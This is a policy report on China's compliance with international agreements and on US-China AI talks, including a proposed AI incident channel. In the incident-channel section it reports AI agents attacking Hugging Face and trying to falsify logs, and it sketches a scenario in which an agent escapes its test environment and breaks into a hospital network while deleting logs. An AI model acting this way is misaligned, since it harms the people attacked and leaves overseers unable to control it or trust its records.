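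In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that the fall in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that world emissions had risen about 13,000 tonnes a year, or a quarter, above the average for the previous decade. They suspected new production, because old foam was unlikely to have begun leaking that much faster. The gap between concentrations in the Northern and Southern Hemispheres had also widened, which placed the source in the north, and readings from Hawaii suggested it was in eastern Asia.

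A year later, a group led by Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol narrowed this down using stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma, which measure the air many times a day and often lie downwind of China. The group used weather models to trace where the air in each sample had been, then worked out which pattern of emissions best explained the readings. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, and most of the increase came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That accounted for at least 40–60% of the global rise. Nobody has located the rest, because the two stations detect little from western China and few others cover India, Africa or South America.

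The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had meanwhile named 18 foam makers in ten provinces that admitted using CFC-11. Their staff said the banned gas was cheaper than the legal substitutes and worked better. Chinese officials at first replied that their inspectors had found far too little illegal gas to explain the scientists' figures. But they also inspected more than a thousand companies, and in 2020 a court in Zhejiang convicted a foam maker that had used about 850 tonnes of CFC-11 in roughly two years.

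CFC-11 emissions from eastern China had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes a year by 2019, according to a study led by Sunyoung Park. They had averaged about 15,000 tonnes in 2014–2017 and about 7,000 before the illegal production began. World emissions also fell. Enforcement after the 2018 report was probably not the only cause. Park's group found that emissions of carbon tetrachloride, from which factories make CFC-11, had started to fall a year or two before CFC-11 emissions did. Some producers may therefore have stopped before scientists published their findings, when Beijing was already closing small polluting factories for other reasons. The illegal production also left up to 112,000 tonnes of extra CFC-11 in Chinese foam, which will leak out slowly.

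This is about the best result one could hope for from a treaty without inspectors, and the conditions were unusually good. The offenders were small companies that broke Chinese law, the government gained nothing from them, and the evidence came from instruments on foreign islands, outside Beijing's control.

### The South China Sea ruling

None of those conditions applied in the South China Sea, where the government itself was the offender. China claims most of the sea with a dashed line on its maps. In January 2013 the Philippines took it to arbitration under the law of the sea convention, which lets one party start a case without the other's consent. China refused to take part, arguing that the dispute was really about who owned the islands, which the convention doesn't cover, and about where to draw maritime borders, which China had excluded from compulsory arbitration in 2006.

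The five arbitrators decided that they could rule on most of the questions without settling either issue. On 12 July 2016 they held unanimously that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources within the line. They also found that Mischief Reef, on which China had built a large artificial island, lay in the Philippines' economic zone. By building such islands, China had damaged coral reefs that the convention obliged it to protect. The ruling was final and binding, but nobody had the power to enforce it, and China called it null and void.

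China hasn't dismantled anything since the ruling. It let Filipino fishermen return to Scarborough Shoal for a time after Rodrigo Duterte, then the Philippine president, visited Beijing in October 2016 and played down the ruling. The arbitrators had found that the fishermen had a right to be there, so China was briefly doing what the ruling required, but as a favour to a friendly president. In recent years its coast guard has driven Philippine boats away with water cannon, and in September 2025 China declared part of the shoal a nature reserve.

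Defenders of China's decision to ignore the ruling won by the Philippines answer that large powers generally do the same. The United States rejected the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment that it had unlawfully supported rebels in Nicaragua and mined the country's harbours, and it has never joined the law of the sea convention. This is a fair reply to American criticism, but it is of little help to the Philippines, which did join. The most useful detail for anyone drafting new rules is that China could have left the convention with a year's notice but stayed. It apparently valued the rest of the convention, including China's role in deep-sea mining, and expected little harm from ignoring one judgment.

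### American charges about tests and germs

The dispute over nuclear testing is harder to judge because the physical evidence is faint. In 2020 the State Department raised concerns about digging and year-round activity at Lop Nur, China's old test site. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno said in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020 and had prepared tests with yields in the hundreds of tonnes. He also accused China of muffling the tests by "decoupling", or setting off a device in a large underground cavity so that it shakes the ground less.

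China called the charge groundless and accused Washington of inventing an excuse to resume its own tests. The timing made the accusation more plausible, since Trump had ordered new American tests three months earlier. But American officials later cited specific evidence, a magnitude 2.75 tremor recorded at a station in Kazakhstan about 700 kilometres from Lop Nur.

Robert Floyd, who heads the test ban treaty's monitoring organisation, first said that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test. His organisation then confirmed that the Kazakh station had picked up two very small events 12 seconds apart, too weak for it to establish the cause. The network can reliably recognise explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, and decoupling can make an explosion look many times smaller. The monitors' records therefore rule out a large ordinary test but not a small hidden one. The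 treaty would allow inspectors to drill at the site, but only once it is in force, and neither the United States nor China has ratified it.

The American accusations about biological weapons are vaguer. The State Department has long said that China never fully disclosed the weapons programme it is thought to have run before joining the convention, and that some toxin research at military institutes could be used for weapons. China says it has never had such a programme. No equivalent of the Kazakh station can monitor laboratories, so outsiders have only the two governments' statements. China's conduct over COVID-19 has not helped its case. A WHO expert group concluded in June 2025 that the available evidence favoured a natural origin, but that China hadn't supplied the records needed to exclude a laboratory accident. American intelligence agencies had already concluded that the virus was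 not a biological weapon.

### How scholars explain the pattern

Alastair Iain Johnston argues in *Social States* (2008) that China was partly socialised by the institutions it joined. Its diplomats copied the institutions' procedures, came to care about praise and criticism from other members, and in some cases changed their minds. His best evidence is the nuclear test ban, which China signed without being paid to, even though it had tested far less than the United States and the ban froze that disadvantage. Johnston thinks China signed largely because it didn't want to be the country that wrecked a popular treaty. Ann Kent's *Beyond Compliance* (2007) studies China's record in bodies dealing with security, finance, the environment and human rights. It finds that China generally learned to comply and sometimes to cooperate beyond what the rules required, but that progress was uneven and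 weakest where the rules touched domestic politics.

Evan Medeiros, who later advised Barack Obama on China, gives American pressure more credit. His *Reluctant Restraint* (2007) traces Chinese policy on nuclear and missile exports from 1980 to 2004 and finds that the United States prompted most of the important changes. After the sale of magnets to Pakistan became public in 1996, the United States held up export loans for projects in China, and within months China promised not to help uninspected nuclear sites. In 1997 it agreed to end nuclear cooperation with Iran, and the Clinton administration opened the way for American companies to sell China reactors. Missile exports changed later and less completely, partly because Beijing linked them to American arms sales to Taiwan.

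Others think China decides rule by rule whether to comply. In *China, the United States, and Global Order* (2011), Rosemary Foot and Andrew Walter found that both countries complied less when a rule clashed with important domestic interests. Jessica Chen Weiss and Jeremy Wallace refined the idea in a 2021 article. They expect Beijing to resist rules on issues central to the Communist Party's hold on power, such as territory, and to comply inconsistently where local officials and companies have conflicting interests.

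Weiss and Wallace's account fits the South China Sea and CFC-11 well. Johnston's and Kent's evidence comes mostly from the 1980s to the early 2000s, when China was weaker and wanted to join many international bodies. Xi Jinping's government seems to mind criticism less. Medeiros's argument suggests that the United States would now find it harder to obtain Chinese promises. It obtained them in the past partly because it could offer reactors, loans and satellite launches in return, and because it kept its own commitments under the regimes it was defending. It now restricts chip sales to China without offering to lift the restrictions in return for better conduct, and it has left several of the regimes.

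AI affects both the party's control of information and its economic plans. If Weiss and Wallace are right, Beijing will probably resist foreign inspectors in its AI laboratories but find it much easier to accept tests for a narrow danger that threatens the party as much as anyone else, such as AI helping people make biological weapons.

### The AI texts China has signed

| Date | Text | China's position |
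|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Call to action on military AI, The Hague | Endorsed |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Signed |
| May 2024 | Ministers' statement, Seoul | Did not sign |
| July 2024 | UN resolution on helping poorer countries use AI | Proposed it; passed without a vote |
| September 2024 | Blueprint on military AI, Seoul | Did not endorse |
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | Signed |
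| February 2026 | A Coruña declaration on military AI | Did not sign |
| February 2026 | New Delhi summit declaration | Signed |
| September 2026 | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Did not sign |
| November 2026 | Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | Did not sign |

China has signed general texts more readily than specific ones, such as the Seoul ministers' promise to work on thresholds beyond which an AI model's risks would be severe, or the Call for Control, which calls for mandatory testing. But the subject matter alone can't explain every refusal. China declined the Seoul blueprint on military AI, which called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, yet Xi agreed to the same point with Joe Biden two months later. He seems to prefer making such promises directly to Washington, or through the UN, to endorsing a text that American allies have drafted.

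Beijing's own proposals began with its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. On 26 July 2025, three days after Trump published his AI plan, China issued a 13-point action plan. Most of the points concern development, including computing infrastructure, shared data, open-source software, common technical standards and training for poorer countries. On safety, the plan proposes sorting AI systems by risk, testing them, and sharing information about threats and emergencies. It doesn't propose limits on any model or a way for governments to check one another.

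China has also written AI into the declarations of groups in which it is influential. Leaders in the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic grouping in Eurasia, adopted a declaration on deeper AI cooperation. Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* prints the text, which names nine of the ten members and omits India.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

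Premier Li Qiang proposed an international AI organisation on the day the action plan came out. Chinese Foreign Ministry official Ma Zhaoxu said at the time that it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and would be open to any willing government, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*. A year later, on 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. Eight more signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), and there were 38 signatories by November.

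SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a briefing for European standards bodies, lists the first 37 members of WAICO. Sixteen are in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe (Belarus, Georgia and Serbia). Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil and South Africa are members, but India and all the G7 countries are not. SESEC quotes a Chinese estimate that the members have nearly half the world's population, but the share is closer to 40%, and more than two-fifths of those people are Chinese. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa have signed both the WAICO agreement and the Call for Control, so some middle powers see no need to choose between them.

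Magliveras (2026) is an article-by-article legal analysis of the WAICO agreement. WAICO may deal only with civilian AI. It is meant to match countries that need AI with suppliers, train people, align technical standards and national rules, and encourage open-source software. It has a Secretariat and a Council of all members, which decides by consensus or, if that fails, by two-thirds of the members present and voting, provided that two-thirds of all members attend. Magliveras calculates that 13 of the original 29 signatories could carry a decision, but under these rules the number should be 14 if nobody abstained. With 38 members it would be 18. China would therefore need partners to win a vote, though probably few that aren't already friendly.

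The agreement gives WAICO no inspectors and no authority over companies. Members pay dues on a scale taken from the Universal Postal Union, and the Council may also accept money from companies and individuals. A member can leave with a year's notice. Magliveras thinks the organisation could still produce binding principles, which UN bodies would then find hard to ignore. That is possible in theory, but members as different as Brazil and Iran would first have to agree on the principles.

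WAICO was barely operating by the end of 2026. It was still settling its leadership when SESEC wrote, and no staff or budget has become known since. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later the Foreign Ministry said that China was the first country to ratify and was still working to get the organisation running, Xinhua reported. Russia's government accepted the agreement on 18 November, according to the Russian state news site Vesti. The agreement needs three ratifications to enter into force. The Russian business site Klerk gives 26 November as the date it entered into force, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree and may have confused the two.

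Members have nevertheless met. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* describes a meeting in Beijing as the organisation's first summit. Iranian officials there proposed a department for AI ethics and complained about sanctions on technology. They also accused the United States and Israel of using AI in the war against Iran, although military AI is outside WAICO's remit. Some members evidently want to use the organisation as a platform against Washington. China says it wants the United States to take part. Shortly before the Shenzhen summit, its ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*.

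Outside experts disagree about the purpose of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of short comments, Michael Caster of the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 argues that it will spread Chinese ideas of state control over information. He thinks officials who train together and adopt the same standards will later defend those standards in more important forums. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, sees it mostly as a new label for projects China already runs with individual countries. She expects Chinese norms to spread more through Chinese models and equipment than through documents. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) similarly argues that Beijing's bid to lead on governance would make little progress without models that people want to use. The Chinese company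 Moonshot AI released one of the strongest, Kimi K3, just before the Shanghai conference.

The resources announced so far support Blablová's reading. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, or about 1,000 a year for more than 100 countries. The places are useful to the officials who get them, but there are too few to shape how governments regulate AI. Free models that run cheaply on local computers will probably reach far more people.

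### What Beijing means by human control

Xi has said for three years that AI must stay under human control. He said it in Shanghai in July, and in Shenzhen on 19 November he told Trump that their countries should work together to ensure it, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). In the same report, Trump asked for cooperation on super intelligence without mentioning control. Xi's statements put China on record as taking seriously a danger that Trump has called a hoax, and other governments can cite them in dealings with Beijing.

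It doesn't oblige Chinese companies to do anything, though. The Call for Control pairs nearly the same phrase with outside testing, and China didn't sign it. The Tribune's commentator concluded that Beijing was content to take the high ground in its rhetoric while conceding nothing on capability. China is stricter at home. Since 2023 companies have had to register public chatbots and submit them to a security assessment before release, though the tests have concentrated on politically forbidden content. Chinese regulators are therefore familiar with testing, and their objection is presumably to foreigners doing it.

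WAICO's promotion of open-source software also makes control harder. Most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone can then run a copy, remove its safeguards and keep using it after the developer has found a fault. Blablová adds that studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to trick into unsafe answers than comparable Western ones, and suggests that WAICO could do real good by spreading better safety tests. Chinese officials reply that open models prevent a few companies from controlling the technology, an argument many developing countries find persuasive. In his July speech Xi also objected to stretching the idea of national security in AI, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). He was complaining about American chip controls, but the same objection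 would apply to a treaty that restricted who may have a powerful model.

### Whether China takes the American place at the UN

Budget contributions are the weakest evidence for the warning, often made by American critics of the withdrawals, that China will fill the vacant seats. China's share of the UN's regular budget has risen from about 1% in 2000 to 20%, close behind the American 22%. But a formula based mainly on national income sets each country's share, and China's doesn't rise when the United States fails to pay. China has also paid late in recent years, which worsened the UN's cash shortage.

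Most American funding for international organizations was voluntary, and China has barely increased its own voluntary contributions. In 2024 the United States gave the World Food Programme about $4.5 billion, and China gave less than a fiftieth of that. China's pledge to the WHO, its most generous response to an American withdrawal, replaces only a fraction of what the United States used to pay. China prefers to spend through its own loans and projects, for which it gets the credit.

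China is more willing to pay for institutions that would be based in China. It has offered to host the secretariat of the treaty protecting marine life on the high seas, which took effect in January 2026, in the city of Xiamen. The offer includes free long-term use of a 15-storey office building and money to help poorer countries attend meetings, according to Global Times' *Chinese envoy makes case for Xiamen to host BBNJ Secretariat* (2026). China says that it is the treaty's largest contributor and that most parties support Xiamen. In November Belgium and Chile announced a rival joint bid, and China's Foreign Ministry responded with six objections, listed in Global Times' *Chinese FM criticizes Belgium-Chile joint bid for BBNJ secretariat*. One of them has merit, since nearly all major international bodies are in Europe or North America. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified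 it, so it has no vote on the secretariat's location.

In 2020 Chinese officials led four of the UN's 15 specialised agencies, those for food, telecommunications, civil aviation and industrial development. They now lead only the food agency. They did best when the United States was paying little attention. In the 2019 election at the food agency, the United States backed a Georgian candidate who got 12 votes to the Chinese winner's 108. The following year American diplomats campaigned hard against a Chinese candidate for the patent agency, and she lost by 55 votes to 28. In 2022 an American won the top post at the telecommunications agency.

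American neglect seems to help China more than American hostility does, and some of the bodies on Trump's exit list now get only neglect. One is the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs, which Chinese diplomats have headed since 2007. Trend's *World Bank, UN join Kyrgyzstan's preparations for 2027 mountain summit* reports that in December the department's current head, Li Junhua, was still co-chairing preparations for a summit on mountain regions. The United States can't remove him by staying away, and it loses a chance to question the department's work.

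China had strong voting support before the American retreat. It won its closest recent contest in the Human Rights Council in October 2022, when members voted 19 to 17 against debating abuses in Xinjiang. The United States took part and was on the losing side. Most developing countries vote with China on many subjects, for reasons that include trade, loans and a shared dislike of outside criticism. America's allies now sometimes vote with China too, as nearly all did on the UN's AI panel, but they were supporting a European-backed plan for scientific advice, and their votes should not be counted as support for Beijing.

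The best test will come at WHO. China has nominated a prominent health official to be WHO's next director-general (Fletcher, 2026, *China Has Nominated Candidate For WHO Director General Whose Name Remains Undisclosed*), and China Daily's *China names candidate for WHO chief* (2026) confirmed the candidacy two days later. WHO's executive board will shortlist up to three candidates, and all members will then elect one by secret ballot in May 2027. The United States will have no vote and can only lobby. A Chinese director-general would take over an agency that has lost its largest donor, and would have to handle any new inquiry into the start of the last pandemic. Some governments that would welcome more Chinese money may hesitate to support the candidate because of this last responsibility.

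## Direct talks on AI between Washington and Beijing

Neither the United States nor China signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models in September 2026, but that same week they agreed to hold direct talks on AI. By December they had started a dialogue, promised an incident channel and, according to the United States, reached an unwritten understanding on military AI.

### The talks of 2024

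Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. Officials held the talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology industry. They issued no joint statement, and no second round followed before Biden left office.

The two presidents got further on 16 November 2024, when they agreed in Lima that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts. A 2022 policy review had already committed the United States to this position, but China had previously avoided stating it. The statement does not specify how much AI may do before a human decides. For example, a president with ten minutes to respond to a warning of incoming missiles would still control the decision, even if the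 warning came from a faulty AI system.

### The summits of 2026

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. After the Beijing summit in May, Trump said they had discussed AI safeguards, but *Trump says he discussed AI safeguards with China's Xi* (Guldogan, 2026) reports that Trump spoke mainly about Xi's view that the two countries were far ahead of everyone else.

The September agreement began with talks in New York between the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and Vice Premier He Lifeng. Bessent proposed that each government alert the other to AI incidents that threaten national security (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). On the day of the summit, Trump posted that China, too, wanted to leave super intelligence alone and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Justice Department). Xi then called for AI to stay under human control in remarks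 at the White House (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI*). Late on 25 September, the White House announced a dialogue on super intelligence and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

In a speech in New York on 10 November about his hopes for the next summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, before the three-way meeting with Putin that produced the nuclear declaration.

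| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, a channel for SI incidents, and agreement to use the term SI | A "China-US AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for AI incidents |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Bessent: humans must be involved in any military decision that SI makes. Trump: some minimum of guardrails is good | Xi called for joint work against AI security risks and for keeping AI under human control |

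The September accounts differ mainly in the name they use. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) uses only "AI". The November accounts differ on substance. Bessent told CNBC that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", which goes well beyond nuclear weapons. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding. China's Foreign Ministry mentioned no military limits. China may have privately agreed to something it didn't want to publish, or Bessent may have treated Xi's general phrase about human control as a promise about military action.

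Trump's remark about guardrails was vague. He told NBC that he and Xi thought it positive to have at least minimal safeguards. When asked what that meant, he said they hadn't gone into definitions, according to a Reuters report carried by HuffPost Greece. The Lima statement was narrower, but both governments put it in writing, so either could later cite it to the other.

The Taiwanese news site UDN reported that the two sides had set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November and were discussing the agenda and attendees. Neither government seems to have published an account of such a meeting by 4 December. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami later in December.

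### What an incident channel needs

Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel but did not define what counts as an incident or name anyone to answer the messages. Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times before the summit that a hotline's usefulness would depend on who staffed it and how much each government cared about it.

A government has to know about an incident before it can warn another government. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the American state broadcaster, that both governments would first need to make their big AI companies report serious incidents. Existing rules are patchy. A California law that took effect in January 2026 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. Since November 2025, China has required network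 operators to report significant cyber incidents within hours, but the rule applies to the victim of an intrusion, not to the developer whose AI agent caused it abroad.

A company may not know that its own AI agents carried out an attack. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face on 11–13 July 2026, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that they were probably responsible, according to its technical report. The agents had also tried to falsify logs. Even if developers had been required to report incidents within 24 hours of discovering them, the warning would have come about a week after the attack ended.

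The two governments also need to agree on what counts as an incident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, investment fund manager Stephen Wu asked whether the term covers a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The channel suits accidents much better, since a government that ordered an attack has no reason to report it.

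The two governments then need a threshold for sending messages. Triolo thinks an AI agent's unauthorised access to computers in the other country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan, also at Brookings, expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chan's threshold would produce few messages, and Bessent's original wording about threats to national security might exclude the hospital case. Triolo's could produce many, but frequent messages help keep staff in practice. The United States and Russia exchanged several New START notices a day, so the people at each end were in practice when something unusual arrived. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy focus on habit in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), an article for the Institute for Security and Technology, which also works on crisis communications for nuclear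 powers.

Both governments need people who can answer urgent messages at any hour. Bessent and He are senior enough to agree on rules, but they run economic policy and lack the technical expertise to interpret a server log. Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions. Sisson adds that a message about nuclear command systems should go quickly to the two leaders. The staff would therefore need written rules on whom to alert, and authority to reply without a minister approving every sentence.

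Finally, both sides will hold back information unless they can limit what they reveal. A hospital's technical report might show a foreign intelligence service how Chinese hospital networks are built, and a developer's logs might show what its unreleased model can do. A first message, though, would need only the times, the addresses of the servers involved and a request to stop the traffic.

### A hospital break-in, hour by hour

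Suppose an AI agent escapes an American company's test environment and breaks into a hospital network in Chengdu. While looking for passwords, it changes settings on a server and accidentally causes the patient records system to fail. It is 3 a.m. in Chengdu and 2 p.m. the previous day in Washington.

| Time since break-in | Without the channel | With the channel |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | The hospital alerts regulators. Staff use paper records and turn ambulances away | The same |
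| 6 hours | Investigators trace the traffic to rented American servers and find deleted logs, which a careful state attacker would also leave | They find the same evidence. Beijing's duty officer sends Washington the times and addresses and asks it to stop the traffic |
| 7 hours | The agent reaches two more hospitals that use the same software supplier | An American duty officer asks the cloud provider who is renting the servers |
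| 9 hours | Chinese cyber units ask for permission to break into the American servers | The AI company stops the test and sends a list of the changes the agent made, which Washington passes on |
| 24 hours | Beijing accuses the United States of attacking hospitals. Washington knows nothing about the test and denies it | The hospital is restoring its records. Beijing protests publicly, but about a company |
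| 8 days | The company realises that its agent was responsible and says so. Washington's honest denial now looks like a lie | The governments are arguing about compensation |

The channel saves the most time between the sixth and ninth hours, because the victim's government knows about the break-in long before the developer does. In this example, the first useful message is a question from Beijing, so the duty to answer quickly matters at least as much as the duty to report.

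The example is an easy case because the cloud provider answers in the evening, the American officer takes the Chinese message seriously, and a company can turn the agent off. If the roles were reversed and the agent ran on a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, the person running it might be in a third country, and Beijing would then have nobody to call to turn it off.

Washington also can't use the channel to prove that the break-in was an accident, because an American government that had ordered the attack would tell the same story about a failed test. Researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, as The Straits Times reported, that it is unclear how either government would assure the other in such a case. Stopping the traffic and handing over the list of changes would still help the patients, even if Beijing didn't believe the American account.

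### The nuclear hotline and launch notices

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of Nikita Khrushchev's letters. In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct link, which opened that August. It was a pair of teleprinter lines. Its designers chose text over voice so that nobody would have to rely on hurried interpretation.

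The hotline between Washington and Moscow was useful in the Middle East war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, Lyndon Johnson sent aircraft towards it and used the hotline to tell Moscow that they were only going to investigate. Soviet commanders could see the aircraft but could not tell why they had been sent. An AI incident channel between Washington and Beijing would carry similar messages.

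Leaders could still send false messages over the hotline between Washington and Moscow. In December 1979 Jimmy Carter used it to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for help, although Soviet troops had just killed its leader.

A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a closer model for AI. Each side promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. The AI channel has no such definition of an incident or threshold for reporting one. Under the 1988 agreement on missile launches, each side gives at least 24 hours' notice of the date, launch area and expected impact area of a long-range test.

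These notices worked partly because the other side could check them. Radars and satellites detect missile launches, so a false notice would quickly be obvious, but nobody can watch an AI test from orbit. Governments also owned every missile, whereas private companies run most AI agents. Even an accurate notice can fail to reach the people who need it. In January 1995 Norway told Russia in advance that it would launch a research rocket, but the message never reached the radar crews. They reported a possible attack, and Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated before the alarm passed.

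China's record with hotlines is worse than the Soviet Union's. A presidential line to Washington has existed since 1998 and a defence line since 2008. After an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter in April 2001, Chinese officials left the American ambassador's calls unanswered for hours. In February 2023 China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Beijing may stay silent to avoid appearing to negotiate under pressure, or its officials may not dare to speak before the leadership has decided. Silence for either reason would be fatal in the hospital case. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that in September the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, so both seem to recognise the problem.

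### The case for talks between two powers

Speed is the strongest argument for direct talks between the United States and China. Bessent made his proposal in New York a few days before the summit, and both governments had accepted it by the end of the week. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, have spent four years on a text that still isn't finished. The United States and China are also the right countries to negotiate about most frontier AI, since their companies build nearly all of it.

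Most experts who spoke to VOA before the Shenzhen summit had modest hopes for the talks. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the realistic goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks. Chan told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely in the foreseeable future. But the agenda could grow. Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese outlet Caixin, proposed that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent had already mentioned testing before release, so this is perhaps the most likely subject for a second agreement.

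The main objection is the lack of verification, and it applies more to the promise on military AI than to the channel. A channel has some value even if nobody checks it, because a false message damages the sender's credibility and a true one helps. A promise to keep humans involved in military decisions has very little value unless the other side can tell whether they are. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the promise would work or how anyone would monitor it. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or could approve a whole operation once. If one approval can cover a whole operation, an army could let software choose hundreds of targets and still keep the promise. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council warned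 on VOA that, without defined limits, commanders in wartime could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

Other countries are not part of the talks, although they are just as exposed to the risks. Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached one of its government health data portals, but it would not be included in a channel between Washington and Beijing. Arguably, two governments have to get a channel working before forty can join it, which is a fair reason to exclude others for the first year or so. It would become a poor excuse if the two powers withheld warnings about a flaw that affected hospitals everywhere, and nothing in the September agreement obliges them to share such warnings.

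Trump and Xi have also made the talks depend on the two of them. "As long as you and I are in charge of things," Trump told Xi in Shenzhen, there would never be a problem. He has about two years left in office. The Geneva talks show the risk, because two presidents announced them, officials met once, and nothing remained after one of the presidents left office. Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, has already set a limit on the talks by writing that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". A duty roster, a shared message format and a monthly test call would do more than another summit to keep the channel working, and none of them requires a treaty.

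### Chip controls in the week of the summit

On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. The interim rule increases scrutiny of chip exports to several countries and stops Chinese companies from renting restricted chips remotely, for example in data centres abroad. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Bessent, the Treasury secretary, was leading the dialogue on AI risks at the time.

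The administration sees no conflict between competing with China on AI and talking to it. Bessent said that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that a technological lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Cold War partly supports him, since Washington and Moscow kept the hotline open while they raced to build missiles. A China Daily editorial published a week before the summit called it contradictory to urge cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports. That complaint is reasonable when applied to a broad partnership, but it is weak against an incident channel, which protects Chinese hospitals regardless of how many chips China can buy.

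Beijing may not keep the two subjects separate, however. It cut off several military talks in August 2022 over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan and stopped nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to the island. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against the new chip rule in the week of the summit, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. If it fails, China could suspend the AI dialogue as an easy way to show displeasure. That could also shut the channel, unless the two governments agree beforehand to keep it open whatever else they suspend.

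## How the weakening of one agreement affects others

The weakening of one agreement can damage others in at least four ways. A government may leave a treaty because another government has left one with few consequences. A member that stops its payments may leave bodies it had no dispute with short of funds. A government that dismisses negotiators and inspectors loses skills that its next agreement would need. And a government that has lost something in one forum may withhold its consent in another. If Beijing responded to an American chip rule by suspending the AI dialogue, for example, a trade dispute would damage an agreement on safety.

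### Precedent

Critics of the American exits mostly worry about the precedent they set. Edie Hofmeister, a lawyer quoted by Farand (2026) in *US presidency*, fears that governments with poor human rights records will conclude that protecting rights is optional. The claim is hard to test, because a government that leaves after the United States usually has reasons of its own. It helps to look at when the government left, what it said, and whether its own reasons would have been enough to make it leave.

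| Agreement | Who left or moved to leave | American position | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster munitions convention | Lithuania (notice September 2024) | Never joined | Russia's war |
| Landmine ban | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland (notice June to August 2025) | Never joined | Russia's war, perhaps with doubts about NATO |
| WHO | Argentina (announced February 2025) | Ordered its own exit 16 days earlier | American example |
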